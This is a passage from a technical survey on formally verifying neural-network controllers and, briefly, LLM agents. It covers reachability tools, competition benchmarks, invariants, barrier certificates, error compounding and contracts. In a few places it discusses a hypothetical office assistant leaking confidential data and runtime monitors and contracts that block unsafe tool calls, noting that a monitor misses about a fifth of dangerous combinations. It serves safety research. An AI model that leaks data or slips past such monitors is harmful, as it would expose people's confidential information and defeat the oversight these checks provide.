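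Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, measured the difference on a standard two-variable problem, in which a network controls an object's acceleration and the state is its position and speed. They compared methods that bound the network and the motion separately with methods that treat them together. A lower error means that the computed sets are closer to the true ones:

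| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network and motion separately, linear bounds | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Together, linear programs | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Together, linear programs, start set in 16 pieces | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Together, semidefinite programs | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Together, semidefinite programs, start set in pieces | 670.26 s | 12 |

A linear program finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, which computers do very quickly. Hu and colleagues' method uses semidefinite programs, which describe each ReLU with quadratic inequalities, some of them relating neurons to one another. This description gives tighter sets but takes much more computation. On this problem, keeping the link between state and control cut the error by a factor of about 400 and took no extra time. Using the 16 pieces then gave a better result than an undivided semidefinite analysis,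 in less than a hundredth of the time.

### Storing the set between steps

Even if a tool keeps the link within each step, its error can grow when it stores the result in a shape that doesn't fit. The simplest shape is a box, with one interval for each variable. Suppose the system rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. A square with sides parallel to the axes becomes a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond has twice the area. The next step rotates this larger box, and the area doubles again. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 256 times as large. This growth is called *wrapping error*. It affects cars and robots in particular, because a change of heading rotates the set of possible positions.

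A *zonotope* avoids the problem for rotations and other linear changes. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \ldots, g_k$, and stands for all the points

$$c + \beta_1 g_1 + \cdots + \beta_k g_k , \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 .$$

A program can rotate the set exactly by rotating the centre and each vector. Non-linear operations add vectors to the list, so the program occasionally has to merge some of them, which loses a little precision. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow products of the coefficients $\beta_i$ and so can represent curved sets. It applies them to both the network and the environment model, so it can track how the two depend on each other. Akinwande and colleagues think this takes more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow.

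A *Taylor model* describes each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that is certain to cover the error. It can follow curved motion closely over many steps, but the polynomials get long. With 12 state variables, a polynomial of degree three can have 455 terms. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models only for the motion. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. This makes larger networks manageable, but converting between the two representations can lose some precision.

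Hu and colleagues compare polytopes, which have flat faces, with ellipsoids. A polytope can fit very tightly if the directions of its faces are well chosen, but choosing them is hard when there are many variables, so they recommend ellipsoids in that case.

### Yes-or-no variables and splitting

Another group of tools turns the problem into a *mixed-integer program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Some of these 0/1 variables record whether each ReLU is on or off, and others record which piece of a piecewise approximation to the motion applies. A general-purpose solver then analyzes the network and the motion together. This method is precise, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

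In the unicycle test problem, a network with 500 neurons steers a simple car. Two mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal, while CORA took 13 seconds on the same version of the problem. Mixed-integer encodings also require ReLU networks, and many controllers use smooth activation functions instead.

*Branch and bound* starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits the problem only where they are too loose, as in the two-neuron example. Closed-loop methods usually split the start set. The pieces are independent, so a computer can work on many at once, but splitting along each additional variable multiplies their number. Halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 pieces.

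### Working backwards from danger

Sometimes an operator knows which states are dangerous but not where a run will start. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) search backwards from the unsafe set. Unlike Bak and Tran, they do not round the inputs. The search produces a set of states that might lead to a collision within a given time, such as two seconds. During operation, it is then enough to check whether the current state is in that set.

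Networks are hard to run in reverse. If a ReLU outputs zero, for example, its input could have been any negative number. Rober and colleagues therefore leave the network out of the first step. Here is their method applied to the system $x' = x + u$, with an unsafe set of $[0.6, 0.7]$ and controls limited to between $-1$ and 0:

1. Find every state from which some permitted control leads into the unsafe set. This gives $[0.6, 1.7]$.
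2. Bound the network over those states. Suppose the result is again $-0.5x \pm 0.1$.
3. Keep only the states from which some control within the bounds leads into the unsafe set. This leaves $[1, 1.6]$.

The exact answer for $u = -0.5x$ is $[1.2, 1.4]$, so the method raises some false alarms but misses no dangerous state.

Most of the looseness comes from the first step, because a large set of candidates loosens the bounds on the network. Splitting the candidates tightens the bounds for the step being computed. But to go back two or more steps, the method also needs bounds that hold over each entire later set, and splitting the candidates doesn't tighten those. Rober and colleagues therefore split the unsafe set as well, which makes all the later sets smaller. With the same computing time, using both kinds of split reduced the error by a factor of nearly ten compared with either alone.

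The same idea works for goals, but the error has to go in the opposite direction. Everett and colleagues compute a set that lies inside the true set of states from which the system reaches the goal, so success is certain from every state in it. A set that was too large could include starting states from which the system misses the goal.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. The organisers run them all on the same server but don't rank them. immrax uses intervals and polytopes and is very fast. It proved in 0.12 seconds that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance when the car in front brakes, a problem that took CORA 3.2 seconds. The times are not strictly comparable, because immrax models the network as adjusting its output continuously, whereas in the official problems the network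 does so at fixed time steps.

The 12 benchmark problems are small. No network has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The state has between two and 12 variables, and the horizons run from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues point out that some of the networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation are larger than any of these. The following table gives CORA's results on some of the problems:

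| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Decisions | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | 50 | proof in 3 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | 50 | proof in 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 50 | proof in 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 30 | proof in 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 30 | proof in 2.3 s |
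| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 10 s | 500 | proof in 227 s, smaller start set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | 40 | undecided after 95 s |

The quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, has to climb to about one metre and stay there. Six of its 12 variables, three for position and three for velocity, can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach also proved that the quadrotor succeeds, but it divided the start set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved this only when those six variables started within 0.004 of zero, which is a hundredth of the original range for each variable and a trillionth of the original volume.

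CORA's proof for CartPole has a similar restriction. The controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and after eight seconds it must hold both almost perfectly still. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the start set to 40 per cent in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the volume. No other tool proved anything about this problem. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the problem is difficult because the controller makes a new decision every 0.02 seconds, and each decision can add some over-approximation.

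In the docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that gets stricter as it comes closer. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows very rapidly over the 40 seconds, even though the motion is linear and the network is fairly simple. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this growth to the speed limit, which is the only non-linear rule in the competition.

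The start set also leaves little room for error. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft obeys the rule if its initial speed along each axis is at most half the official maximum.

Developers can make it far easier to prove something about a controller by training it with the proof in mind, as the two navigation controllers show. Both are networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained the standard controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in individual states. For the robust controller, they adjusted the weights using whole sets of states around each one. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed 640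 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax could handle only the robust one.

The tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also showed that the controller for a simple model of an aeroplane lets it leave the permitted region. When JuliaReach started every uncertain variable at its highest value, the aeroplane left the region within seven of the controller's decisions.

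The organisers used the same 12 problems in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The most visible progress was in speed. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum, for example, now takes 14 minutes, down from 40.

### CLIPPER

The best verifiers for single decisions combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. Akinwande and colleagues' program CLIPPER extends this approach to closed loops. It treats all the steps up to the horizon as one large calculation. At each step, the network and the equations of motion together compute the next state from the current one.

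The equations contain terms such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading, and methods designed for networks have no ready-made bounds for such products. CLIPPER computes limits for each term on a grid of points, then fits one flat surface below those limits and another above. These surfaces are linear bounds like those for a neuron, so CLIPPER can trace a late state back through all the earlier steps to the start. By default it uses a faster method that stores a box after each step, and it traces back only when the boxes are too loose.

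CLIPPER can also split a set of possible states in the middle of a run. Suppose that after 15 steps the heading of a car could be anywhere between 80 and 100 degrees. The program can treat the runs with a heading below 90 degrees at that step separately from the others. Every run belongs to at least one of the two cases, so a proof for both covers them all. In each case, the flat surfaces for the following steps fit the cosine more closely because they only have to cover half the range. The program then has to recompute the later sets for each case.

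Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the start set, using 96 pieces in each case. Splitting in the middle of the run made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller on two test problems, but the calculation took 25 and 15 per cent longer.

CLIPPER can also split individual neurons, but on the competition problems it always split a state instead, because it picks the split with the greatest expected improvement. In the unicycle's network, only seven of the 500 neurons could switch between on and off in the first pass. Most of the looseness came from the equations of motion, so a better method for networks alone would have helped very little.

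The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 cases from nine of the competition's problems, converted to discrete time steps. CLIPPER solved ten of them and CORA eight. These totals include cases where the rule is false and the tool only had to compute the reachable sets. Of the eight cases where the rule holds, CLIPPER proved it in six and CORA in five.

The extra proof is for attitude control, where a network must turn a rigid body without passing through a forbidden range of positions and speeds. CORA proved this case in the competition, which uses continuous time, so CLIPPER's lead depends on how the researchers modelled the system. CLIPPER was the fastest tool on most of the cases it solved, but CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation controllers. CORA also produced the smallest final set in six cases, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this mainly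 to CLIPPER's use of boxes, which introduce wrapping error when the heading changes.

CLIPPER could not prove the quadrotor or docking cases, and neither could any other tool in this comparison. It also left most of a harder problem unsolved, in which a neural network has to brake a car for an obstacle using camera images that a second network generates from the distance. The state has only two variables, distance and speed. Earlier researchers had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and could neither prove safety nor find a collision for 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, some with a short calculation showing that the car would stop in time even if the network never braked. The other 2,752 were still unsettled after 120 hours of computing on a powerful graphics processor.

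### Why a transcript is different

Reachability tools need a state with a fixed number of numerical variables, but a language agent's state includes its transcript. Two numbers can describe every value between 1 and 2, and a network's output over that interval usually stays within useful limits. Text has no such intervals. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a verifier could draw a box around the numbers for several messages, but almost every point in that box would correspond to no text, and the proof would have to cover those points too. Listing the messages one by one is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ messages of 100 tokens.

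The networks are also far too large, with billions of parameters where those in the competition have at most 1,000 neurons.

The environment is just as much of a problem. An engineer can set upper and lower limits on a gust of wind, but when the office assistant opens a file or reads a colleague's reply, the only limit certain to hold may be the maximum length of the text. After one such step, the computed set would contain every transcript that extends the current one with text up to that length.

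A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, any reply up to the length limit is possible, including the one that leaks the customer data. Because that reply is actually reachable, a tighter over-approximation can't remove it, and neither could a perfect calculation.

The procedure does work if a short list of yes-or-no facts, like Baheri and Wei's, replaces the transcript. For the office assistant, two facts could be enough: whether it has read a confidential file, and whether it has sent an email outside the company afterwards. Under the unconstrained-agent assumption, we can compute the reachable set exactly because there are at most four states.

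## When guarantees about steps add up to a guarantee about the run

A program can list every state the office assistant can reach because there are only two yes-or-no facts to track. Most systems have too many states for that, and the tools for neural controllers cover only a limited number of steps. We can avoid both limits by looking for an invariant, a single set of states that the system never leaves, instead of computing a new set for every step.

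### The invariant rule

Let $I$ be a set of states, and suppose that three things are true:

1. Every allowed starting state is in $I$.
2. No state in $I$ is unsafe.
3. From any state in $I$, every permitted action leads back into $I$, whichever allowed response the environment gives.

Then no run reaches an unsafe state, however long it lasts. In symbols, let $S_0$ be the starting states, $U$ the unsafe states, $A(s)$ the actions permitted in state $s$, and $F(s,a)$ the states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$. The conditions are

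$$S_0 \subseteq I, \qquad I \cap U = \varnothing, \qquad F(s,a) \subseteq I \ \text{ for all } s \in I,\ a \in A(s).$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The run starts in $I$. If it is in $I$ after $t$ steps, the agent takes some permitted action, and every state that can follow is also in $I$, so the run is still in $I$ after $t+1$ steps. Every state of the run is therefore in $I$, which contains no unsafe state.

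The proof doesn't depend on why the agent chooses an action, so it holds for any policy that takes only permitted actions. But every state of $I$ must have at least one permitted action. For a software agent, stopping and doing nothing is usually such an action, but a car at speed doesn't have that option.

### A car that passes every check and still crashes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres away. Its controller makes one decision per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s each second. A safety check permits any action that doesn't cause a collision within the next second.

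At a steady speed the car covers 20 metres in that second, so the check lets it continue without braking. The gap is now 5 metres. Even with full braking, the car would travel 17.5 metres in the next second, so it hits the obstacle. The crash was unavoidable from the start, because a car at speed $v$ that slows at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, which here is $400/10 = 40$ metres.

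The check was correct about what it tested. Let $I$ be the set of states in which some action avoids a collision for one second. This set includes the starting state and contains no collisions. The problem is that a permitted action takes the car from a gap of 25 metres, which is in $I$, to a gap of 5 metres, which isn't. So $I$ fails the requirement that permitted actions keep the state in $I$.

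A better candidate is the set of states from which the car can still stop in time if it brakes now. With gap $d$, that means

$$d > \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

Braking keeps the car in this set. In one second of braking it travels $v - 2.5$ metres and its speed falls to $v - 5$. The new stopping distance is $(v-5)^2/10 = v^2/10 - v + 2.5$, so the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by $v - 2.5$ and the difference between them stays the same. (A car slower than 5 m/s comes to rest within the second, before it has used up the gap.)

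If the car carries on at the same speed, it uses up $v$ metres before the controller can react again. The remaining gap, $d - v$, must still be longer than the stopping distance. So the check should permit this only if

$$d > v + \frac{v^2}{10}, \qquad \text{or in general} \qquad d > vT + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

for a reaction time of $T$ seconds. At 20 m/s the car needs a gap of more than 60 metres. If it wants to speed up by 2 m/s during the next second, the same reasoning gives 69.4 metres. Here is a run under the new check, starting 90 metres away:

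| Time | Gap | Speed | Needed to stop | Needed to carry on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 90 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | over 60 m | carry on |
| 1 s | 70 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | over 60 m | carry on |
| 2 s | 50 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | over 60 m | brake |
| 3 s | 32.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | over 37.5 m | brake |
| 4 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | over 20 m | brake |
| 5 s | 12.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | over 7.5 m | brake, though it could carry on |
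| 6 s | 10 m | 0 m/s | 0 m | – | stopped |

The new check also looks only one second ahead. It works because it tests whether the car will still be in the invariant after that second, which is a stricter condition than not having crashed.

The guarantee depends on the braking rate that the check assumes. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop. A car that starts braking 45 metres from the obstacle will hit it, even though it obeyed the check throughout.

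### The same rule for an office assistant

We can give the office assistant an invariant by recording whether it has read a confidential file and forbidding outside email once it has. The invariant is "no confidential text has left the company, and the record is correct". When the assistant reads a confidential file, the record is updated, and the assistant can no longer send outside email.

This fails if confidential text can reach the assistant in some other way. Suppose a colleague pastes salary figures into an ordinary message. The assistant's transcript now contains confidential text, but the record still shows that the assistant has read none. This violates the invariant, so the next email may leak the figures.

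The contracts in *ToolGate* work on a record of this kind. The software blocks a call unless the record meets the tool's precondition, and discards the result unless it meets the postcondition. Only results that pass this check can change the record, but discarding a result doesn't undo what the tool did, such as sending an email. So a rule about effects on the world has to be in the precondition.

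Another approach is to judge the whole sequence of calls so far. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a framework for scientific agents that includes a component for doing this. In tests, the component detected 78.8 per cent of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed. This is a large improvement, but about a fifth still went undetected.

### From a proof about a network to a proof about its runs

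The proof of φ₃ did little for the aircraft because neither its input region nor its output condition came from an analysis of the loop. The invariant rule supplies both. An *envelope* is a rule that states which actions are permitted in each state. Engineers can use one to turn a single-decision guarantee into an outcome guarantee:

1. Prove, using the environment model, that any controller that stays inside the envelope keeps the system in an invariant.
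2. Verify that the network's output is inside the envelope for every state in that invariant.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove that the envelope proof and the network check together guarantee that the system stays safe for an unlimited time while the network controls it. This holds even though the envelope proof doesn't involve the network and the network check doesn't involve the motion. They write the envelope proof in a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and check it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

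A toy example comes from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. A car at position $p$ must stay at positive positions. Its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly and runs at least once every $T$ seconds. The envelope permits $v$ if $p + Tv > 0$, and the invariant is $p > 0$. For a network $g$ that receives the position and returns a velocity, what remains to be verified is

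$$\text{for every } p > 0, \quad p + T\,g(p) > 0 .$$

This is an ordinary property of one output, which most network verifiers can check. If it holds, the car's position stays positive forever.

Realistic envelopes contain squared terms, like the one in the stopping distance above, and many combinations of "and" and "or". Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that replaces curves with straight pieces, passes the simpler questions to a standard verifier, and then checks each apparent counterexample exactly. For one set of aircraft networks, their tool produced about 19,000 separate questions, while the obvious way of splitting up the condition could have produced 39 trillion.

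### What the car study proved

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car following another on a single-lane highway. Their envelope requires that the follower can stop behind the car in front, even if the follower's brakes perform as weakly as they ever might and the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Any action other than braking must also leave room for another reaction time, as in the obstacle example.

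They proved that a controller inside this envelope never causes a collision, however long the trip. The proof allows the reaction time to vary up to a limit, the braking force to vary within a range, and the other car to change its acceleration at any moment. It assumes two cars in one lane, known limits on speed and acceleration, and a start from which braking can still prevent a crash. A matching proof covers the case where the other car is behind.

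The neural networks did not pass verification. The first chooses between braking, holding the car's speed and accelerating. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had found 14,917 regions of inputs where the choice falls outside the envelope. Such a choice does not always lead to a crash, since the car in front may never brake hard. In simulations from these regions, Prebet and colleagues recorded 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. They recorded 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

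They suspected that the training was at fault, because the simulated drivers rarely brake hard. They trained a second network, starting 80 per cent of the runs inside the invariant and giving other cars a 15 per cent chance of an emergency stop at each decision. This network drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier, now checking traffic of up to five cars, still found 11,059 regions outside the envelope. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

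In 181 and 40 of these cases respectively, the car crashed even when the researchers made it brake fully, because the simulator moves the cars in coarse time steps. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed under full braking, but in almost all of these cases it still crashed when the network controlled it.

The simulator's default controls also differed from the written specification. By default, "brake" only lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 speeds up to 15 when told to brake. The proof does not cover a car with such controls, so Prebet and colleagues had to train networks that brake directly.

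So there is a proof for the envelope but not for either network. Software that checked each of the first network's actions against the envelope, and replaced the ones that failed, still reduced its crashes behind a braking car from 996 in 1,000 runs to none.

Teuber and colleagues had more success with aircraft. They analysed eight networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend, one for each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They took the envelope from earlier work and proved that the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe. This result applies only if the intruder flies level and the encounter starts inside the invariant, and it leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict". The other six networks had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one example, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network tells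 the pilot to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders also found failures in the two networks that were proved safe for level intruders.

Nobody can carry out the network check for a language model, because it would have to cover every transcript the invariant allows. The envelope proof is still possible because it doesn't involve the model, but software then has to check each action during the run, as in Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent framework.

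### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ of the state that defines an invariant. $B$ is negative at every allowed starting state and zero or more at every unsafe state, and no permitted step can raise it from negative to zero or above. The states where $B$ is negative therefore satisfy all the conditions of the invariant rule. For the braking car, $B = v^2/10 - d$ works. It equals $-10$ when the car in the table starts to brake and stays at $-10$ until the car stops.

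For many systems nobody knows a suitable formula for $B$, so researchers train a second neural network to take its place and then have to verify that network too. Teuber and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024 and found that researchers had verified such certificates for continuous motion only with simple linear controllers, and that comparable work on unlimited time had handled networks of at most 30 neurons. Teuber and colleagues' aircraft networks have 270 neurons, and they avoid the need for a second network by reusing invariants that control engineers have already worked out by hand.

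### When every step carries some risk

The invariant rule needs certainty at each step. If a step may go wrong with some probability, the risks accumulate. Let $E_t$ be the event that the agent causes harm at step $t$. The *union bound* is

$$P(\text{harm within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; P(E_1) + P(E_2) + \cdots + P(E_n).$$

It holds whether or not the steps are independent, because adding the probabilities can only count a bad run too often. The *chain rule* is exact:

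$$P(\text{no harm within } n \text{ steps}) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ is safe} \mid \text{all earlier steps were safe}).$$

Suppose the risk at the next step is at most $\varepsilon$ after every safe history. Each factor is then at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so the probability of harm is at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is never more than $n\varepsilon$. For 1,000 steps this gives:

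| Risk per step | Union bound | Risk if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 1% |

If each of a thousand steps has a one in a thousand chance of failure, the union bound only shows that the run's risk is at most 100 per cent, and the actual risk is 63 per cent if the steps are independent. At one in ten thousand per step, the risk is at most 10 per cent, whether or not the steps are independent. A threshold that seems strict for one reply can be very loose for a run. If an agent exactly meets Wadhwa and colleagues' threshold, with a 0.9 chance of a good reply to each prompt regardless of what came before, it will produce at least one bad reply in 65 per cent of ten-prompt runs.

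The words "after every safe history" are essential. Suppose we know only that the risk at each of 1,000 steps, averaged over all runs, is 0.001. Then one run in a thousand goes wrong if the failures all occur in the same runs, but every run goes wrong if each failure occurs in a different run.

An average over a set of test prompts is even less reliable, because the agent may face a different mix of prompts in a real run. For example, if one test prompt in 10,000 contains a confidential file and the assistant always leaks the file when it sees one, its measured risk is 0.0001 per prompt. Adding up that risk over 1,000 steps would give at most a 10 per cent chance of a leak. This bound fails once the assistant opens such a file during a real run, because every later prompt then contains the file and the assistant is certain to leak it.

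### Errors that compound

Research on imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, has studied this change of inputs in detail. Suppose the model picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that over $T$ steps

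$$\text{model's expected cost} \;\le\; \text{expert's expected cost} + T^2\varepsilon .$$

When the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the square comes from two factors of $T$. By the union bound, the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the run is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a run with a departure can have up to $T$ extra mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, the bound is 10 extra mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed the same throughout. The total can't exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

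A departure does so much damage because it can take the model into states that the expert never visited and its training did not cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts a sequence of yes-or-no answers. Each answer depends on the previous one, so a wrong answer makes all the later ones wrong until another error cancels it. A model that errs 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous answer will, on average, get about 29 of 100 answers wrong when it has to rely on its own previous answers.

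The same paper gives a much better bound if we measure $\varepsilon$ in the states the model itself reaches. If one wrong action, followed by the expert taking over, adds at most $u$ to the total cost, then the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the run when $u$ is fixed. To train the model to make few mistakes in the states it reaches, Ross and colleagues let it act, ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, add the answers to the training data, and repeat.

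The bound helps only when mistakes are recoverable. If a driver travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 70 metres carries on for one second too long, an expert can still take over and stop in time, but no expert can if the gap is 50 metres.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that error need not grow with the square of the run's length, even when the model learns only from recordings. Their result covers training with the logarithmic loss, the standard method for language models, which penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the expert's choice. Added up over a run, these penalties measure how much probability the model gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so the training fits the model to whole runs.

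In their proof, the important quantity is the probability that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. For an expert that doesn't act at random, this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because until the first disagreement they visit the same states. The shift in states therefore adds nothing. If rewards over a run total at most $R$, the training data contain $n$ expert runs, and the training chooses among $|\Pi|$ possible policies, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the model's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

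$$\frac{8R \,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

The guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the run. If there are a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a reward of 1 for finishing the task, then with 95 per cent confidence the model's success rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand.

Several conditions must hold for the penalty to disappear. One of the possible policies must match the expert exactly. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise the number of possible policies grows with the length of the run. The total reward must also stay bounded. If every step can earn a reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to the run's length. If the expert also acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

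In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

Guarantees are harder to get for controllers with continuous outputs, such as steering angles, because a model almost never matches the expert's output exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the systems damp out disturbances when left alone. The result applies to any smooth, deterministic model that learns only from the expert's runs. Those runs are consistent with two different systems, and a correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. In the paper's simulations, a controller that did nothing had smaller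 errors than every trained one. Planning several actions at a time helped, and in theory so do demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. If the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's runs avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

Even the result of Foster and colleagues has limited use for judging a safety claim. It compares the agent's average reward with an expert's, so it allows rare disasters, and the expert may also be unsafe. It also assumes that the environment responds as it did during the demonstrations, but an attacker can easily change how it responds.

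### Contracts between components

An agent usually works with other software, and different teams may verify the different parts. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component relies on and what it provides. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the usual definition. A component $M$ with assumption $A$ and guarantee $P$ satisfies its contract if $P$ holds in every system that contains $M$ and where $A$ holds. If another component ensures $A$ without relying on anything from $M$, then $P$ holds for the two together.

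*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this to an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only amounts within the authorised limit. A customer's refund request is a trigger inside the guarantee, not part of the assumption, and it creates a duty to respond during the run.

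Guarantees become harder to combine when components rely on each other. Abadi and Lamport point out in *Composing Specifications* that a component has to behave correctly only when its environment does, and that each component is part of the others' environments. Suppose the refund agent is guaranteed to pay eventually if the finance service eventually approves, and the finance service is guaranteed to approve eventually if the payment eventually appears in its ledger. If both wait for ever, the customer never gets the refund, but both guarantees still hold because neither condition was met.

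According to *A Logical View of Composition*, such circular reasoning is unsound in general but sound for safety rules under some extra conditions. The usual condition is a delay, meaning that each component's guarantee must hold at the next step if the other's has held so far. Suppose the agent keeps to the limit as long as all the limits it has received were valid, and the service sends valid limits as long as all past refunds were correct. If both start correctly, neither can fail first, and they can't fail together either. This is the invariant rule again, with "both guarantees have held so far" as the invariant. Without the delay, both could fail at the same moment, because each guarantee would only have to hold if the other held at that moment.

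In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport require a component's guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than its assumption about the environment. If the contract said only "if the assumption holds throughout the run, so does the guarantee", a component could break its guarantee first, as long as the environment broke the assumption later. For example, a faulty limit at step 9 would excuse an agent that overpaid at step 3. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) uses the same idea for computer networks and writes the time explicitly into each component's condition.

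Contracts can also be probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-layer design for language agents in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The chain rule then gives the probability that all the guarantees hold. If each of the three guarantees holds with probability 0.99, given that the earlier ones held, all three hold with probability of about 0.97.

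Every chain of contracts ends in an assumption that no component guarantees. For example, a company can verify its own finance service, but it can't verify that a customer's message is honest.

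## Writing the environment model and the safety rule

Many of the assumptions that no component guarantees are about the environment, such as how a pilot reacts to an instruction or who is on a mailing list. Engineers write these assumptions into the environment model, often as small technical choices. Changing one of these choices can change whether the same controller is judged safe.

### One controller, two verdicts

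VerticalCAS is a problem from the 2026 competition for closed-loop verification tools. An aircraft is descending towards the altitude of another aircraft, the intruder, which is flying level. Each second, a neural network gives the pilot an instruction, such as to stop descending or to climb. The pilot decides how sharply to respond, and the problem allows three accelerations for the milder instructions. At each of the next ten seconds, the aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder.

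Some tools can't efficiently follow every choice the pilot might make, so Sasaki and colleagues let them assume a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, or one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove the rule for the first pilot and refute it for the second. JuliaReach's analysis covered only the first pilot, so its verdict for this start is a proof.

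We can check this by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, the smallest gap allowed, and the networks tell the pilot to stop descending or to climb in each of the first three seconds. The middle response is then 9.4 feet per second squared and the weakest is 8.05:

| Time | Gap, middle response | Gap, weakest response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 129 ft | 129 ft |
| 1 s | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft |
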